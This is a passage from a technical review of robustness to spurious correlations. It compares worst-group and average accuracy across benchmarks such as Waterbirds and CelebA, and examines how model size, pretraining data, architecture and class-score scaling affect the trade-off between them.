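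| Deep feature reweighting | 89.0% | 73.7% | 64.4% | 63.8% | 66.2% |

JTT scores 9.3 points below ERM on CelebA and 12.2 points below it on CivilComments. These two benchmarks have the most imbalanced classes of the four, so the first network's mistakes there may identify the rare class more than the minority groups. A poor choice of $T$ could also explain the lower scores.

Deep feature reweighting's score of 89.0% on Waterbirds may partly reflect the makeup of the validation set. Half of each kind of bird in that set is on each background, so balancing the set by class also balances the backgrounds. If SubpopBench's version of the method refits on validation data, as the original does, it benefits from group-balanced data without seeing a group label. Classifier retraining, which uses the skewed training set, reached only 76.3%. On CelebA, where the validation set keeps its natural mix,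 deep feature reweighting did no better than class resampling, and on MultiNLI it scored below ERM.

Yang and colleagues found that, across the datasets with spurious correlations or imbalanced classes, balancing helped substantially when applied to the last layer but hardly at all when applied to feature learning. With rare attributes, the gains came from balanced feature learning instead. ERM features can therefore be good enough for these four benchmarks but not for every kind of shift between groups.

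### The highest scores on each benchmark

The next table lists the highest worst-group accuracies, averaged over several runs, in the comparisons by Idrissi et al., Kirichenko et al. and LaBonte et al. Average accuracies are weighted by each group's share of the training data. The results date from 2021 to 2024, and later methods may do better.

| Benchmark | Method | Average | Worst group | Group labels used |
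|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Deep feature reweighting | 94.2% | 92.9% | Validation |
| CelebA | Spread Spurious Attribute | 92.8% | 89.8% | Validation |
| MultiNLI | Group DRO | Not reported | 78.0% | Training and validation |
| CivilComments, sixteen groups | Deep feature reweighting | 87.2% | 70.1% | Validation |
| CivilComments, four groups | Three-to-one class mixture | Not reported | 77.6% | None needed |

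For MultiNLI, the closest result with both accuracies comes from Sagawa and colleagues, who reported 81.4% average and 77.7% worst-group accuracy for group DRO. On CivilComments, group upsampling reached 72.0% in the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues, but LaBonte and colleagues classify that as a four-group score.

The ranking of the top methods on CelebA means little, because Spread Spurious Attribute leads deep feature reweighting by 1.5 points, which is fewer than three of the 180 photographs of blond men.

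## Effects of pretraining data, model size and architecture

Pretraining data can change a network's worst-group accuracy by more than 30 points under the same training objective. A larger network can have higher, lower or unchanged worst-group accuracy, depending on the objective and whether it starts from pretrained weights. Comparisons between convolutional networks and vision transformers give mixed results.

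### Larger models under group reweighting

The best-known evidence that size can do harm comes from Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, a different paper from the group DRO study by Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues. An overparameterised model is one with more than enough capacity to fit every training example. The main experiments trained models of increasing size with the objective

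$$
\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\hat p_{g_i}}\,\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i),
$$

where $\hat p_{g_i}$ is the training share of example $i$'s group. This is group upweighting.

The CelebA models were ten-layer ResNets trained at widths from 1 to 96. The Waterbirds models all used the same fixed, pretrained ResNet-18 and differed only in the size of the classifier on top of it. This classifier was a logistic regression on $m$ numbers, with $m$ between 1 and 10,000, computed by multiplying the network's features by a random matrix and setting negative results to zero.

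| | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Size with the best worst-group accuracy | Width 1 | 90 random features |
| Its worst-group accuracy in training | 87.6% | 82.3% |
| Its worst-group accuracy in testing | 74.4% | 73.4% |
| Worst-group test accuracy of models that fit all training data | Falls below 40% | 57.6% at best |

Average accuracy improved with size on both benchmarks, so larger models moved right and down on the plot, away from the rising trend among ERM models. But the small models are not a good alternative, since the narrowest CelebA network had an average accuracy of 88.7%, only two points more than labeling every test face non-blond would give.

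In the same experiments, the average accuracy of ERM models also rose with size, to 95.4% on CelebA and 95.8% on Waterbirds, but their worst-group accuracy changed little. It stayed below 50% on CelebA at every width and was about 56% on Waterbirds.

Later papers do not always make this distinction. LaBonte and colleagues write that the 2020 study found the harm under "class-imbalanced ERM", but that study found it under group reweighting. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, discussed below, and *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) both describe the objective correctly. The distinction matters in practice because a developer without group labels cannot use group reweighting.

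### Why large models memorise the exceptions

Sagawa and colleagues explain why larger models can harm worst-group accuracy in terms of memorisation. A large model can fit all the training data in many ways, and they argue that training favours the one that requires the least memorisation. Relying on the background and memorising the minority groups can require less memorisation than relying on the bird and memorising every image in which it is hard to recognise.

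Suppose that the bird features fail on 10% of Waterbirds training images and that the background features always identify the background. The numbers to memorise are then:

| Training set | Images | Relying on the background | Relying on the bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 4,795 | 240 | About 480 |
| Subsampled to equal groups | 224 | 112 | About 22 |

On the full training set, a model has fewer examples to memorise if it relies on the background than if it relies on the bird. Reweighting the groups does not change either number, so a model that can memorise freely still relies on the background. With subsampling, relying on the bird leaves fewer examples to memorise. A small model cannot memorise the 240 exceptions to the background pattern, and reweighting heavily penalises errors on them, so it has to use the bird.

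The paper proves a version of this for linear classifiers. Each input has one core feature, one spurious feature and many noise features that let the classifier memorise single examples. With enough noise features, training leads to the classifier with the smallest weights that fits all the data with a fixed margin. If the spurious feature is precise enough, some classifier that ignores the core feature satisfies

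$$
\|w\|^2 \le \gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2\, n_{\min}}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2},
$$

while every classifier that ignores the spurious feature has

$$
\|w\|^2 \ge \frac{\gamma_3\, n}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}.
$$

Here $n_{\min}$ is the number of minority examples, $n$ the total number of examples, $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$ the approximate squared length of each example's noise vector, and the $\gamma$s are positive constants. The first bound grows only with $n_{\min}$, so the model learns the spurious solution when minority examples are a small enough fraction of the data.

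Under the theorem's full conditions, the large classifier misclassifies at least two thirds of the worst group, while one without noise features can misclassify less than a quarter. But the theorem requires at least 2,000 majority examples for each minority example, and Waterbirds has 19. The theorem therefore shows that the mechanism is possible but does not predict how strong it is on the benchmarks.

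Simulations with milder settings support the explanation better. They used 3,000 training examples, 90% of them in the majority groups, and core features that were much noisier than the spurious ones. A small model had the best worst-group accuracy, 71.5%, while the largest models levelled off at about 45%. When the spurious features carried no signal or the groups were equal in size, large models had the best worst-group accuracy instead.

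On the real images, larger models also improved in both average and worst-group accuracy when subsampling made the groups equal in size. A large CelebA network trained this way scored 88.9% on average and 84.9% in its worst group. The small reweighted network had almost the same average, 88.7%, but scored 74.4% in its worst group. If blond men were the worst group for both networks, the 10.5-point gap is about two and a half standard errors.

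A strong weight penalty improved the large reweighted models but did not always keep them from doing worse than smaller ones. On CelebA, a small network still had the best worst-group accuracy, while on Waterbirds, larger models did better over the range tested.

### Larger pretrained models under standard training

In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) studied how model size affects the worst-group performance of ERM when group labels are unavailable. They varied the depth and width of ResNets and BERT, the depth of VGG networks, and the width of MobileNets. They trained every model until it fitted nearly all the training data, and kept the training settings the same within each series of models. They also compared pretrained and random initial weights.

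| Starting weights | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Worst-group accuracy rises with size | No clear change | Rises with size |
| Random | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

On Waterbirds, worst-group error was about 18% lower for a pretrained ResNet-152 than for a pretrained ResNet-18. The paper does not specify whether this is a relative reduction or a difference in percentage points.

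The contrast between the two rows suggests that capacity alone does little for worst-group accuracy under ERM. A pretrained ResNet-152 is larger than a pretrained ResNet-18, but it also learned better features from ImageNet before training on Waterbirds. When both networks start from random weights, the larger one has no better worst-group accuracy. The gains from size in the pretrained series may therefore come from pretraining.

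Pham and colleagues also repeated the random-feature experiment on Waterbirds with ERM. Worst-group error fell as they added features, then stayed around 50% beyond 1,000 features. Since the data and type of model matched those in the 2020 study, the training objective is the most likely reason why worst-group error did not rise with model size here.

### How class balancing changes the effect of size

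LaBonte and colleagues added a third condition, class balancing. They fine-tuned six sizes of the recent convolutional network ConvNeXt-V2 (3.4 to 87.7 million parameters) and five sizes of BERT (4.4 to 109 million), each with three random seeds and again without early stopping.

With a suitable form of class balancing, larger models generally had higher worst-group accuracy. The gains reached 12 points among models that fitted all their training data and 40 points among models that did not. Without balancing, or with the wrong kind, worst-group accuracy stayed level or fell as models grew, with the clearest falls on CivilComments. Even with balancing, it dropped slightly on CivilComments once models were large enough to fit the whole training set, but kept rising past that point on Waterbirds and CelebA.

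They then repeated the ResNet experiments of Pham and colleagues with class balancing. On Waterbirds, balancing made the benefit of model size much larger. On CelebA, it raised the worst-group accuracy of all the ResNets, but larger ResNets still did no better than smaller ones, although ConvNeXt-V2 did improve with size on the same data. The network family can therefore determine whether size appears to matter.

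The table sets out the results by objective.

| Objective | Starting point | Effect of size on worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Group reweighting | Random weights (CelebA), fixed features (Waterbirds) | Falls |
| ERM on group-subsampled data | Same | Rises |
| ERM | Same | Poor at every size |
| ERM | Pretrained, fully fine-tuned | Rises, stays level or falls, depending on the dataset |
| ERM with suitable class balancing | Pretrained, fully fine-tuned | Mostly rises |

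The findings on model size are therefore mostly compatible. Greater size is harmful when a model can memorise a small minority and gains little from better features, but it helps when the larger model has better pretrained features and the data are balanced enough for it to learn to use them.

It is harder to tell whether larger pretrained models stay on the ERM trend. LaBonte and colleagues report that average accuracy rises consistently with model size, with or without balancing, and infer that it behaves very differently from worst-group accuracy. But their captions describe this average as training accuracy, which does not show where a model falls on a plot of test accuracies, particularly once training accuracy has reached 100%.

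### Larger pretraining datasets

SubpopBench contains the most direct comparison of pretraining data. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 and ViT-B, a mid-sized vision transformer, from public weights. ImageNet-1K has 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-21K extends it to 14 million images in 21,841 classes. SWAG has 3.6 billion public Instagram images, with hashtags in place of labels.

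The comparison also includes four methods of pretraining without class labels. SimCLR, Barlow Twins and DINO learn from images alone, while CLIP learns to match images with their captions. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for models chosen by worst-class validation accuracy.

| Network | Pretraining | ERM | Last layer refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1K, class labels | 67.0% | 89.6% |
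| | ImageNet-21K, class labels | 74.5% | 88.3% |
| | ImageNet-1K, SimCLR | 70.1% | 79.2% |
| | ImageNet-1K, Barlow Twins | 67.3% | 89.8% |
| | ImageNet-1K, DINO | 72.9% | 87.9% |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-1K, class labels | 49.4% | 81.2% |
| | ImageNet-21K, class labels | 69.9% | 88.9% |
| | SWAG, hashtags | 82.7% | 88.6% |
| | ImageNet-1K, DINO | 63.9% | 90.0% |
| | OpenAI's 400 million image-text pairs, CLIP | 26.5% | 77.4% |
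| | LAION-2B, 2.32 billion image-text pairs, CLIP | 45.2% | 78.4% |

For ViT-B under ERM, worst-group accuracy rises by 20.5 points when the pretraining data changes from ImageNet-1K to ImageNet-21K, and by another 12.8 points from ImageNet-21K to SWAG. The first step increases the number of images about 12-fold and the second about 260-fold, so the gain per additional image shrinks quickly. The type of label changes too, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the number of images.

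The evidence for ResNet-50 is weaker. Its 7.5-point gain from ImageNet-21K disappears when the researchers choose models by worst-group validation accuracy, which gives 76.5% for ImageNet-1K and 74.5% for ImageNet-21K. The selection rule alone changed the ImageNet-1K model's accuracy by 9.5 points. The tables don't report variation between runs, but elsewhere in SubpopBench the standard deviation for ERM on Waterbirds is 4.7 points, which is enough to cast doubt on the ResNet gain, though not on the 33-point gain for ViT-B.

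On CheXpert, the chest X-ray dataset, larger pretraining datasets consistently help only the transformer, which improves from 40.4% to 47.5% and then 52.5%. ResNet-50 drops from 59.2% with ImageNet-1K to 45.3% with ImageNet-21K, although Yang and colleagues describe the gains from larger pretraining datasets as consistent. Everyday photographs may be less useful for reading X-rays.

The finding that pretraining with class labels generally beats self-supervised pretraining has exceptions on Waterbirds. With ERM and selection by worst-class accuracy, all three self-supervised ResNets match or beat the one pretrained on ImageNet-1K labels, and a ViT-B pretrained with DINO beats one pretrained with class labels by 14.5 points. These networks were all pretrained on the same 1.2 million images, so the amount of pretraining data is not the only thing that matters.

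### Better features or a better last layer

Retraining the last layer narrows the differences between the networks in the table. The eleven networks range from 26.5% to 82.7% under ERM and from 77.4% to 90.0% after last-layer retraining. Moving ViT-B from ImageNet-1K to SWAG pretraining adds 33.3 points under ERM but only 7.4 after retraining. Most of the networks had learned usable bird features, and they differed mainly in how much weight their original last layers gave those features.

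Izmailov and colleagues report worst-group accuracy of up to 97% on Waterbirds and 92% on CelebA, which they reached by choosing a better architecture and pretraining dataset and then refitting the last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues did the same kind of refit on a ResNet-50 and reached 92.9% and 88.3%. A better backbone (the pretrained network beneath the last layer) thus seems to add about four points on each benchmark.

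Four points is more than three standard errors on Waterbirds, but little more than one on CelebA if the score there depends on the 180 blond men. The backbone alone could not have produced the CelebA result, because the best of the 78 ERM models reached only 51% worst-group accuracy.

Those 78 models are also the best evidence on whether pretraining moves a network along the curve. Although their pretraining varied widely, they follow a single trend on Waterbirds, which rises except for one flat stretch. Better pretraining therefore seems to move an ERM model along this trend, while refitting the last layer moves it above the trend. SubpopBench does not test this because its comparison of pretrained weights doesn't include average accuracies.

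The slope of the trend hints at what pretraining changes. In the two-feature toy model, suppose that the noise $\sigma$ falls while $r$, the reliance on the spurious feature, stays the same. If $z$ is the probit of majority accuracy and $s=(1-r)/(1+r)$, worst-group accuracy rises by

$$
\frac{s\,\varphi(sz)}{\varphi(z)}
$$

points for each point of majority accuracy, where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution. At 99% majority accuracy, this is at most 3.9 for any positive $r$. The trend that Izmailov and colleagues fitted has a slope of 8.3. If the toy model is a fair guide, better networks must also rely less on the background, which agrees with the way refitting narrows the gaps between them.

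### Whether the test images were in the pretraining data

A network might do well on Waterbirds because it saw the bird photographs during pretraining. The composite images are specific to the benchmark, but the birds in them come from Caltech-UCSD Birds photographs, which have been public since 2011. That dataset comes with a warning that some of its photographs also appear in ImageNet. SWAG and the image-text collections come from the open web, so they could contain more copies.

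Including a source photograph in the pretraining data would mainly help a network recognise the bird, since the original photograph has a different background from the composite. It would therefore help most in the minority groups, where the background is misleading. Even without exact copies, ImageNet's labels include many bird species, so networks pretrained on it are trained directly on the core feature.

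Overlap between the pretraining data and the test images seems unlikely to explain the whole pattern. The two CLIP networks were trained on hundreds of millions or billions of web images and had the lowest ERM scores in the table. Training on more images, possibly including the test birds, did not keep them from relying on the background. A firmer answer would require removing near-copies of the test birds from the pretraining data and retraining the networks.

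### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

A convolutional network builds features from small neighbourhoods of pixels, whereas a vision transformer divides the image into patches and can relate any two patches from the first layer. Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, compared the two on three benchmarks. They found that transformers were more robust when pretrained on a large enough dataset, and attributed this to better generalisation from the examples that contradict the spurious correlation.

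SubpopBench allows comparisons between ResNet-50 and ViT-B with the same pretraining. NICO++, the third dataset in the table, shows 60 kinds of object in six settings, such as grass and water. Each cell gives the worst-group accuracy of ResNet-50 and then ViT-B, both trained by ERM.

| Pretraining | Waterbirds | CheXpert | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K, class labels | 67.0% / 49.4% | 59.2% / 40.4% | 40.0% / 33.3% |
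| ImageNet-1K, DINO | 72.9% / 63.9% | 43.0% / 43.4% | 39.5% / 40.0% |
| ImageNet-21K, class labels | 74.5% / 69.9% | 45.3% / 47.5% | 40.0% / 50.0% |

With ImageNet-1K labels, the convolutional network leads on all three datasets. With ImageNet-21K, which has 14 million images, the transformer leads on two of them and narrows the gap on Waterbirds from 17.6 points to 4.6. This fits the condition Ghosal and colleagues attach to their result, although the transformer still trails on Waterbirds and there is no ResNet result with SWAG to compare with its best score. The NICO++ figures are also imprecise because each group has only 50 test images, which gives a standard error of about 7 points.

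Differences in tuning may account for some of the gaps. Yang and colleagues list a range of learning rates for ResNets but no separate range for transformers, which may need different ones. ViT-B also has over three times as many parameters as ResNet-50, so comparing the two changes both architecture and size.

LaBonte and colleagues found that architecture changed the level of worst-group accuracy but usually not the ranking of balancing methods. Swin, a transformer that works on local windows of the image, responded to model size and class balancing much as ConvNeXt-V2 did. The 78 models of Izmailov and colleagues include both convolutional networks and transformers, and one trend describes them reasonably well, with little sign that transformers as a class depart from it.

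### CLIP with and without fine-tuning

The low CLIP scores in SubpopBench come from networks that use only CLIP's image encoder and were fine-tuned on Waterbirds by ERM. They do not measure CLIP as a zero-shot classifier, which has no training on Waterbirds and picks the class whose short description, such as "a photo of a waterbird", best matches the image.

Fine-tuned and zero-shot CLIP can fail for different reasons. Fine-tuning exposes CLIP to the 95% correlation in the Waterbirds training set and may also damage features CLIP learned in pretraining. Refitting the last layer brings the two CLIP networks only to 77.4% and 78.4%, the lowest refitted scores in the table, so the last layer is not their only problem. Zero-shot use avoids both risks but is still affected by the correlation in CLIP's own training data, since photographs of waterbirds presumably show water more often than forest.

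Zero-shot models are also a poor test of Miller and colleagues' accuracy-on-the-line conjecture, which covers only models trained by ERM. A zero-shot model's training-weighted average accuracy does not measure how well it learned its own training distribution.

All the image networks in this comparison use pretraining methods and datasets from 2022 or earlier, so their rankings may not hold for newer image-text models.

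### Language models on MultiNLI and CivilComments

Larger models improve worst-group accuracy more reliably on MultiNLI than on CivilComments. Pham and colleagues found that deeper and wider pretrained BERT models had higher worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI, while the size of BERT models trained from scratch made almost no difference. LaBonte and colleagues also found large gains from size on MultiNLI. Even their largest BERT model did not fit all the training data, which makes the memorisation that Sagawa and colleagues describe less likely. MultiNLI also has balanced classes, so size can help without further balancing.

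Yang and colleagues compared five language models on CivilComments. The table gives worst-group accuracy under two ways of choosing the ERM model and after last-layer retraining without group labels.

| Model | ERM, chosen by worst class | ERM, chosen by worst group | Last layer refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 65.6% | 66.2% | 62.4% |
| SciBERT | 61.1% | 61.1% | 62.5% |
| RoBERTa | 61.0% | 63.1% | 61.6% |
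| DistilBERT | 51.8% | 59.6% | 61.8% |
| GPT-2 | 14.7% | 14.7% | 51.7% |

RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained on much more text, with a more efficient procedure. It still scores 3 to 5 points lower than BERT on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments. SciBERT, which was pretrained on scientific papers, does about as well as RoBERTa on this dataset. More pretraining data therefore did not bring the gain on CivilComments that it brought for ViT-B on Waterbirds.

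Refitting the last layer brings four of the five models within a point of one another, so their ERM scores differ mostly because of the last layer. GPT-2 gains 37 points, and its ERM score of 14.7% may reflect a decision threshold that labels very few comments toxic.

DistilBERT, which has 40% fewer parameters than BERT, scores 13.8 points lower under one model-selection rule and 6.6 points lower under the other. About half of the apparent effect of size thus depends on the selection rule. The largest BERT in the scaling experiments has 109 million parameters, so these results are weak evidence about language models with billions.

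## Whether raising worst-group accuracy must cost average accuracy

Most methods that raise worst-group accuracy on these benchmarks lower average accuracy. In the tuned comparison by Sagawa and colleagues, group DRO lowered it by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Whether such a loss is necessary depends on what the developer can change. If the trained network is fixed, moving its decision threshold usually raises one accuracy and lowers the other. If the developer can use any classifier, the loss depends on how well the core feature identifies the label and can be close to zero.

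### Scaling the class scores of a trained model

A classifier gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest one. In *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, Seonguk Seo and Bohyung Han multiply each class's score by its own fixed factor before comparing the scores. Suppose a CelebA network gives a face 0.3 for blond and 0.7 for non-blond. Multiplying the blond score by 3 raises it to 0.9, so the prediction changes to blond. With two classes, this is the same as lowering the threshold for blond from 0.5 to 0.25.

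The network needs no retraining, so one trained model can produce a curve of worst-group accuracy against average accuracy. Seo and Han try 401 factors, from $1.05^{-200}$ to $1.05^{200}$, and each gives one point on the curve. They choose the factor on a group-labelled validation set and apply it to the test set.

On CelebA, a ResNet-18 trained with ERM scored 95.5% on average and 34.5% in the worst group. With a scaling factor chosen for worst-group accuracy, it scored 92.2% and 82.1%. With a factor chosen for average accuracy, it scored 95.8% and 45.0%, both higher than without scaling. The factor can be chosen using few labels, but the results become unreliable with very few. With 1% of the validation set, worst-group accuracy still averaged 79.2%, but its standard deviation over three runs was 10.3 points.

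### Comparing whole curves

Comparing unscaled ERM with group DRO mixes two possible differences: the models' features and their positions on the trade-off curves between average and worst-group accuracy. To separate them, the table compares the models after scaling both for worst-group accuracy. Each pair gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy. Seo and Han do not report average accuracy at the same setting for CivilComments.

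| Benchmark | Scaling | ERM | Group DRO | Worst-group lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | None | 95.5% / 34.5% | 93.2% / 88.4% | 53.9 |
| | By class | 92.2% / 82.1% | 93.7% / 89.7% | 7.6 |
| | By class and cluster | 91.5% / 87.2% | 93.5% / 90.0% | 2.8 |
| Waterbirds | None | 97.2% / 76.3% | 95.8% / 88.0% | 11.7 |
| | By class | 97.2% / 81.6% | 96.4% / 89.1% | 7.5 |
| | By class and cluster | 94.1% / 89.3% | 96.0% / 90.8% | 1.5 |
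| CivilComments | None | 54.5% (worst group) | 67.7% (worst group) | 13.2 |
| | By class | 65.5% (worst group) | 68.8% (worst group) | 3.3 |
| | By class and cluster | 67.0% (worst group) | 69.6% (worst group) | 2.6 |

Class scaling removes 86% of group DRO's lead on CelebA, 75% on CivilComments and 36% on Waterbirds. On CelebA, the scaled group DRO model still has higher worst-group and average accuracy, so its curve lies above ERM's.

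Methods that train without group labels look worse in this comparison. On CelebA, when each method's scaling factor is chosen only to maximize worst-group accuracy, Just Train Twice reaches 82.9% and Learning from Failure 78.7%, against 82.8% for ERM. Seo and Han also find that class reweighting gives a combination of average and worst-group accuracy that ERM can reach by scaling. They infer that existing training methods may adjust predictions without learning better features. That seems right for these methods on CelebA, but too strong for group DRO, which keeps part of its lead over ERM after scaling.

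Wei, Narasimhan and colleagues (2023) independently found much the same pattern in *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts*, where they applied a single scaling factor to ERM ResNet-50 networks. Worst-group accuracy rose from 44.9% to 79.4% on CelebA, but only from 70.7% to 77.1% on Waterbirds. Group DRO without scaling reached 88.2% on CelebA and 89.9% on Waterbirds.

Waterbirds gains less because both of its classes contain a minority group. A higher scaling factor for "waterbird" raises accuracy on waterbirds on land but lowers it on landbirds on water. Using a separate set of factors for each value of the attribute (the background, in Waterbirds) avoids this conflict. In Seo and Han's experiments, ERM's worst-group accuracy with this method reached 88.5% on CelebA and 89.3% on Waterbirds, level with unscaled group DRO.

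The attribute is unknown at test time, so the method trains a second classifier to predict it. On CelebA, group labels for 0.1% of the training images (about 163) were enough to reach 88.4% worst-group and 92.4% average accuracy. Scaling by cluster, a rougher substitute, sorts images into 20 clusters by their features and gives each cluster its own scaling factors.

Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021), in *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation*, had already argued that ERM's low worst-group accuracy comes from its threshold. The scores of their ERM networks differed between subgroups by a consistent shift. Using a separate threshold for each value of the attribute can correct this shift, and they found this correction competitive with changes to training. Larger models could improve in both average and worst-group accuracy with it.

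### The set of best achievable pairs

Scaling shows what one network can do, but the limit for all classifiers is a frontier, the set of pairs of average and worst-group accuracy at which neither can rise without the other falling. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (2023) makes the corresponding distinction for fairness measures. The frontier depends only on the data distribution and the chosen measure, while a particular classifier may fall short of it. Closing that shortfall can improve both accuracies, but moving along the frontier always lowers one of them.

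An example with one core score makes the frontier computable. Let the label be $y = \pm 1$, with both values equally common. The core score $c$ has mean $\mu y$ and standard deviation 1. The classifier can also see an attribute $a = \pm 1$, which matches the label 95% of the time. Given the label, $c$ and $a$ are independent, so the log-odds that $y = 1$ are

$$
2\mu c + a\ln 19 .
$$

The classifier with the best average accuracy therefore predicts the sign of $c + at$ with $t = \ln 19/(2\mu)$. For any $t$, majority accuracy is $\Phi(\mu+t)$ and minority accuracy is $\Phi(\mu-t)$. At $t = 0$ the classifier ignores the attribute and all groups have equal accuracy. This classifier also maximises group-balanced accuracy, so no other classifier has higher worst-group accuracy.

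| $\mu$ | Best rule for the average: average / minority | Attribute ignored: both | Average lost | Minority gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.0% / 31.8% | 84.1% | 11.8 | 52.3 |
| 2 | 99.2% / 89.7% | 97.7% | 1.5 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 99.95% / 99.4% | 99.87% | 0.08 | 0.5 |

The correlation is 95% in every row, and only the clarity of the core feature changes. That change reduces the loss in average accuracy from almost 12 points to less than a tenth of a point.

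Intermediate values of $t$ give the rest of the frontier. As $t$ falls, each extra point of minority accuracy costs

$$
0.95\,e^{-2\mu t} - 0.05
$$

points of average accuracy. The cost is zero at the best rule for the average and rises to 0.9 at $t = 0$. With $\mu = 1$, raising minority accuracy from 31.8% to 50% costs 0.6 points of average accuracy, going on to 69% costs another 3.2, and the last 15 points cost 8.0. So some cost is unavoidable for a classifier already at the best average, but the first improvements are nearly free. Insisting on equal accuracy in all groups is what makes them expensive.

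Class scaling cannot reach these pairs because it adds the same constant to the score for both values of $a$, which helps one minority group and harms the other. Factors that depend on the attribute do change $t$, so they can reach the whole frontier if the model's probabilities are accurate. Wei and colleagues prove a related result for class weights, where the best correction multiplies the true probability of each class by its desired weight divided by its frequency. Their bound on a trained model's shortfall grows with the error in its estimated probabilities.

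### How much the benchmarks force

The same reasoning works with the real group sizes. In CelebA's training set, non-blond faces outnumber blond ones by 48 to 1 among men and by 3 to 1 among women. If a network's core score is equally clear in all four groups, and its accuracy without help from the attribute is 94% on Waterbirds and 91% on CelebA, the group sizes determine the rest. These two accuracies are close to the averages that Kirichenko and colleagues reached by last-layer retraining.

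The measured values in the table's first two rows come from Wei and colleagues, and those in the last row come from Kirichenko and colleagues. Each pair gives average and worst-group accuracy.

| | Waterbirds, calculated | Waterbirds, measured | CelebA, calculated | CelebA, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best rule for the average; ERM | 98.4% / 58.9% | 98.1% / 70.7% | 95.2% / 45.8% | 95.3% / 44.9% |
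| The same with class scaling | 98.1% / 72.9% | 98.0% / 77.1% | 89.1% / 79.7% | 90.7% / 79.4% |
| Attribute ignored; last layer refitted | 94% / 94% | 94.2% / 92.9% | 91% / 91% | 91.3% / 88.3% |

The calculation is fitted to the last row, so the calculated and measured averages there agree by design. In the first two rows, every calculated CelebA value is within two points of the measured one. An ERM network that classifies only 45% of blond men correctly may therefore be close to the best average accuracy its features allow. The fit is worse on Waterbirds, where ERM relies less on the background than the rule that maximizes average accuracy would. Some of the agreement on CelebA may be luck, since a single Gaussian score only crudely approximates a network's features.

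With these features, equalizing accuracy across groups lowers average accuracy by about 4 points on each benchmark. Better features would reduce this loss. If a stronger backbone reached 97% accuracy in every Waterbirds group, the calculated loss would fall from 4.4 points to 2.1.

Better features could reduce the loss in average accuracy that comes with raising worst-group accuracy, but how far depends on the labels. The Waterbirds label follows from the bird's species, and someone who knows birds can usually tell a gull from a sparrow whatever the background. A good enough network could therefore separate the classes very clearly using the bird alone, and almost no loss in average accuracy would be unavoidable. Most of the loss measured on Waterbirds seems to come from the limits of current features.

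Blond hair shades gradually into brown, and lighting changes how it looks. When a face is borderline, a classifier that maximizes average accuracy uses the fact that blond men are rare, and a better network can't remove the ambiguity. Raising worst-group accuracy on CelebA therefore seems to make some loss of average accuracy unavoidable, but the size of that loss is unknown without a measure of how consistently people tag the same faces.

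Random labelling mistakes affect the trade-off differently from borderline cases. Suppose the core feature gives a clear answer that disagrees with the recorded label in 4% of cases, whatever the attribute. If the attribute matches the label 95% of the time, following the core feature still gives the best average accuracy, so every group scores 96% and there is no trade-off. If the rate of labelling mistakes rises above 5%, following the attribute gives the best average, and minority-group accuracy drops to zero. For CelebA's men, the switch would come at about 2%, because there are 48 non-blond men for every blond man.

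The labels in MultiNLI and CivilComments record human judgements about meaning and toxicity. Annotators can reasonably disagree on whether one sentence follows from another or whether a sarcastic comment is toxic. They probably disagree most on borderline texts, so these datasets should resemble CelebA more than Waterbirds. On CivilComments, much of the loss in average accuracy probably comes from the threshold between the classes, as the group DRO results suggested. MultiNLI, by contrast, has balanced classes, and group DRO's loss of 1.4 points there may reflect a real benefit from using negation words on unclear sentences.

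Ambiguity may also differ between groups. If taggers apply "blond" less consistently to men than to women, even an ideal classifier would do worse on blond men. *Fairness With Minimal Harm* (2019) shows that in such cases a classifier can equalise the groups' errors only by doing worse than necessary on some group. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (2020) avoids this by choosing, among the Pareto-efficient classifiers, the one with the smallest worst-group risk. Worst-group accuracy follows the same principle, because lowering the accuracy of the better groups does not in itself raise it.

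### Real trade-offs and avoidable losses

Repeated training runs give evidence of a trade-off. Seo and Han plotted several runs of each method on CelebA and found that, for every method, average accuracy fell as worst-group accuracy rose. Teney and colleagues found inverse relations between accuracy on ordinary data and accuracy on shifted data in multiple real-world datasets, including Camelyon17-WILDS.

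The cost can also be much larger than on the four benchmarks. On SpuCoSun, the dataset with four classes and sixteen groups, Joshi and colleagues report these results for the version in which networks learn the spurious feature later:

| Method | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 96.0% | 29.3% |
| Just Train Twice | 88.8% | 55.8% |
| EIIL, which infers groups from an ERM model | 76.1% | 65.9% |
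| Spread Spurious Attribute | 83.9% | 68.7% |
| Group balancing | 79.1% | 69.9% |

Group balancing gains 2.4 points of worst-group accuracy for each point of average accuracy it loses, compared with about 8 for group DRO on Waterbirds. Joshi and colleagues conclude that, with the same number of groups, having more classes makes it harder to keep average accuracy high. But some of the loss in average accuracy on SpuCoSun is avoidable, since Spread Spurious Attribute beats EIIL by 7.8 points in average accuracy and 2.8 points in worst-group accuracy.

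Waterbirds provides similar evidence against ERM. When Seo and Han scaled group DRO by class and cluster for average accuracy, it scored 97.1% on average and 83.2% in the worst group, compared with 97.2% and 76.3% for unscaled ERM. The 0.1-point difference in average accuracy is well within the variation between runs, so group DRO was 6.9 points better in the worst group with almost no loss in average accuracy.

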